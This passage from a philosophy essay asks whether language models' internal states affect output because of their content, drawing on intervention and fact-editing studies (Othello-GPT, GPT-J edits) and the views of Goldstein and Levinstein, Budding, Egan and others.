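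Language models seem to contain structures of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which the relations between colour words in text-only models partly matched people's judgements of which colours look alike. An experimenter could test O'Brien's idea by distorting this structure. For example, moving a model's state for "orange" away from "red" and towards "blue" should make the model treat orange as more like blue. If such changes had the predicted effects throughout the colour space, the structure that resembles colours would itself be guiding the model's behaviour.

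That would be better evidence for O'Brien than a single switch from "are" to "is", but relabelling would still be possible. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a network that adds numbers by moving around a circle, so the total starts again from zero after a certain point. With twelve positions, adding 5 to 9 gives 2. The circle resembles both the hours on a clock face and the twelve notes of an octave. As Egan points out, structural matches are easy to find. If the match gives the vehicle its content, something else must determine whether that content concerns hours or notes.

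### What edits to language models show

Goldstein and Levinstein use intervention experiments to argue that language models meet Fodor's condition that genuine representations must have causal powers. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose predicted moves change to match edits to its representation of the board. They also imagine a model that continues "I ate these" with "apples". If changing its state for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely, that is causal evidence that the model uses the state. They conclude that there is "direct evidence of the causal effectiveness of LLM representations".

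This conclusion is reasonable if "representation" means the vehicle, the state that carries the content. The experiments show that certain states affect the output, and other evidence may show that those states have contents. But it doesn't follow that the states affect the output *because of* their contents, any more than a vending machine accepts a quarter because of where it was made.

Besides causal powers, Goldstein and Levinstein use four other conditions for representation: that a state carries information, takes part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, has a structure that mirrors what it represents, and emerged through selection. They argue that language models meet all of them. Together, these conditions make a stronger case that the models have representations, but the objection about content still applies, because a state could meet every condition and still affect the next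 layer only through its numerical values.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, is more careful about the difference. She asks whether language models have "tacit knowledge" in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. A network has tacit knowledge only if inputs that share a meaning lead to their outputs through a shared internal mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor. For example, one mechanism might produce "Paris" after both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to".

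Another network could give the same answers by memorising each sentence separately. We can distinguish the two networks by intervening on them. In the first network, changing the common factor should change the answers to all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower but not those about the Brandenburg Gate. In the network that memorised, changing the mechanism for one sentence should change only the answer to that sentence.

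Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in the language model GPT-J. They changed the weights of a middle layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. An edit based on one sentence usually changed the model's answers to paraphrases too, and left unrelated facts mostly unchanged. Budding calls this preliminary evidence that the layer contains something like a causal common factor.

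She is cautious partly because the edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected other facts. A later study found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method for locating a fact may not find where the model stores it. She also doubts whether researchers are justified in interpreting interventions causally as freely as they do, and suggests checking the interventions against Woodward's criteria.

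Budding notes that a common factor need not have a meaning that anyone could state. Davies's condition requires only that the factor's effects follow the meanings of the inputs and outputs. Edits that carry over to paraphrases therefore show that the model's causal structure groups sentences by meaning, but not that the meaning of the internal state causes this grouping.

Still, such experiments weaken one version of the objection. Changing the content always requires changing the vehicle, but experimenters can often change the vehicle and keep the content the same. In the two-neuron example from the beginning, (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both represent a plural subject. Suppose that replacing one with the other leaves the verb as "are", while changing either to (1, −3) produces "is". The verb then depends less on the exact numbers than on whether their sum is positive, and the sum is positive exactly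 when the state represents a plural subject.

An explanation in terms of "the subject is plural" is therefore at the right level of detail, unlike a list of exact activations. It also identifies which other states would have the same effect. A critic can reply that "the sum is positive" works just as well and is still a fact about the vehicle. The experiment gives no reason to prefer the description in terms of content, but it shows why that description is so useful.

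### Where further experiments could help

Some of these positions make claims that experiments on networks could refute. If distorting a model's colour space had no effect on how it treats colours, O'Brien's account would not apply to that structure. If swapping two "plural" states often changed the verb, the content "plural" would be at the wrong level of detail. Egan's view can also be corrected in particular cases, because interventions can show that a network does not compute the function a researcher assigned to it.

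To test Shea's claims, a researcher has to change how the network's internal states relate to the world, as in the test with scrambled codes, and measure how often the answers are right. Patching can identify the state whose relation to the world matters, but by itself it does little to explain why that relation makes an answer successful.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as content and what counts as causal relevance. Egan, Rescorla, and Harbecke and Shagrir could all agree on the result of every intervention. Egan would describe the mathematical function behind those results and treat "same shape" as a gloss. Rescorla could count a change in content as a cause, and Harbecke and Shagrir could argue that content remains relevant because the physical states realise more than one formalism. Further interventions would not change their minds, because none of them predicts a different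 result.
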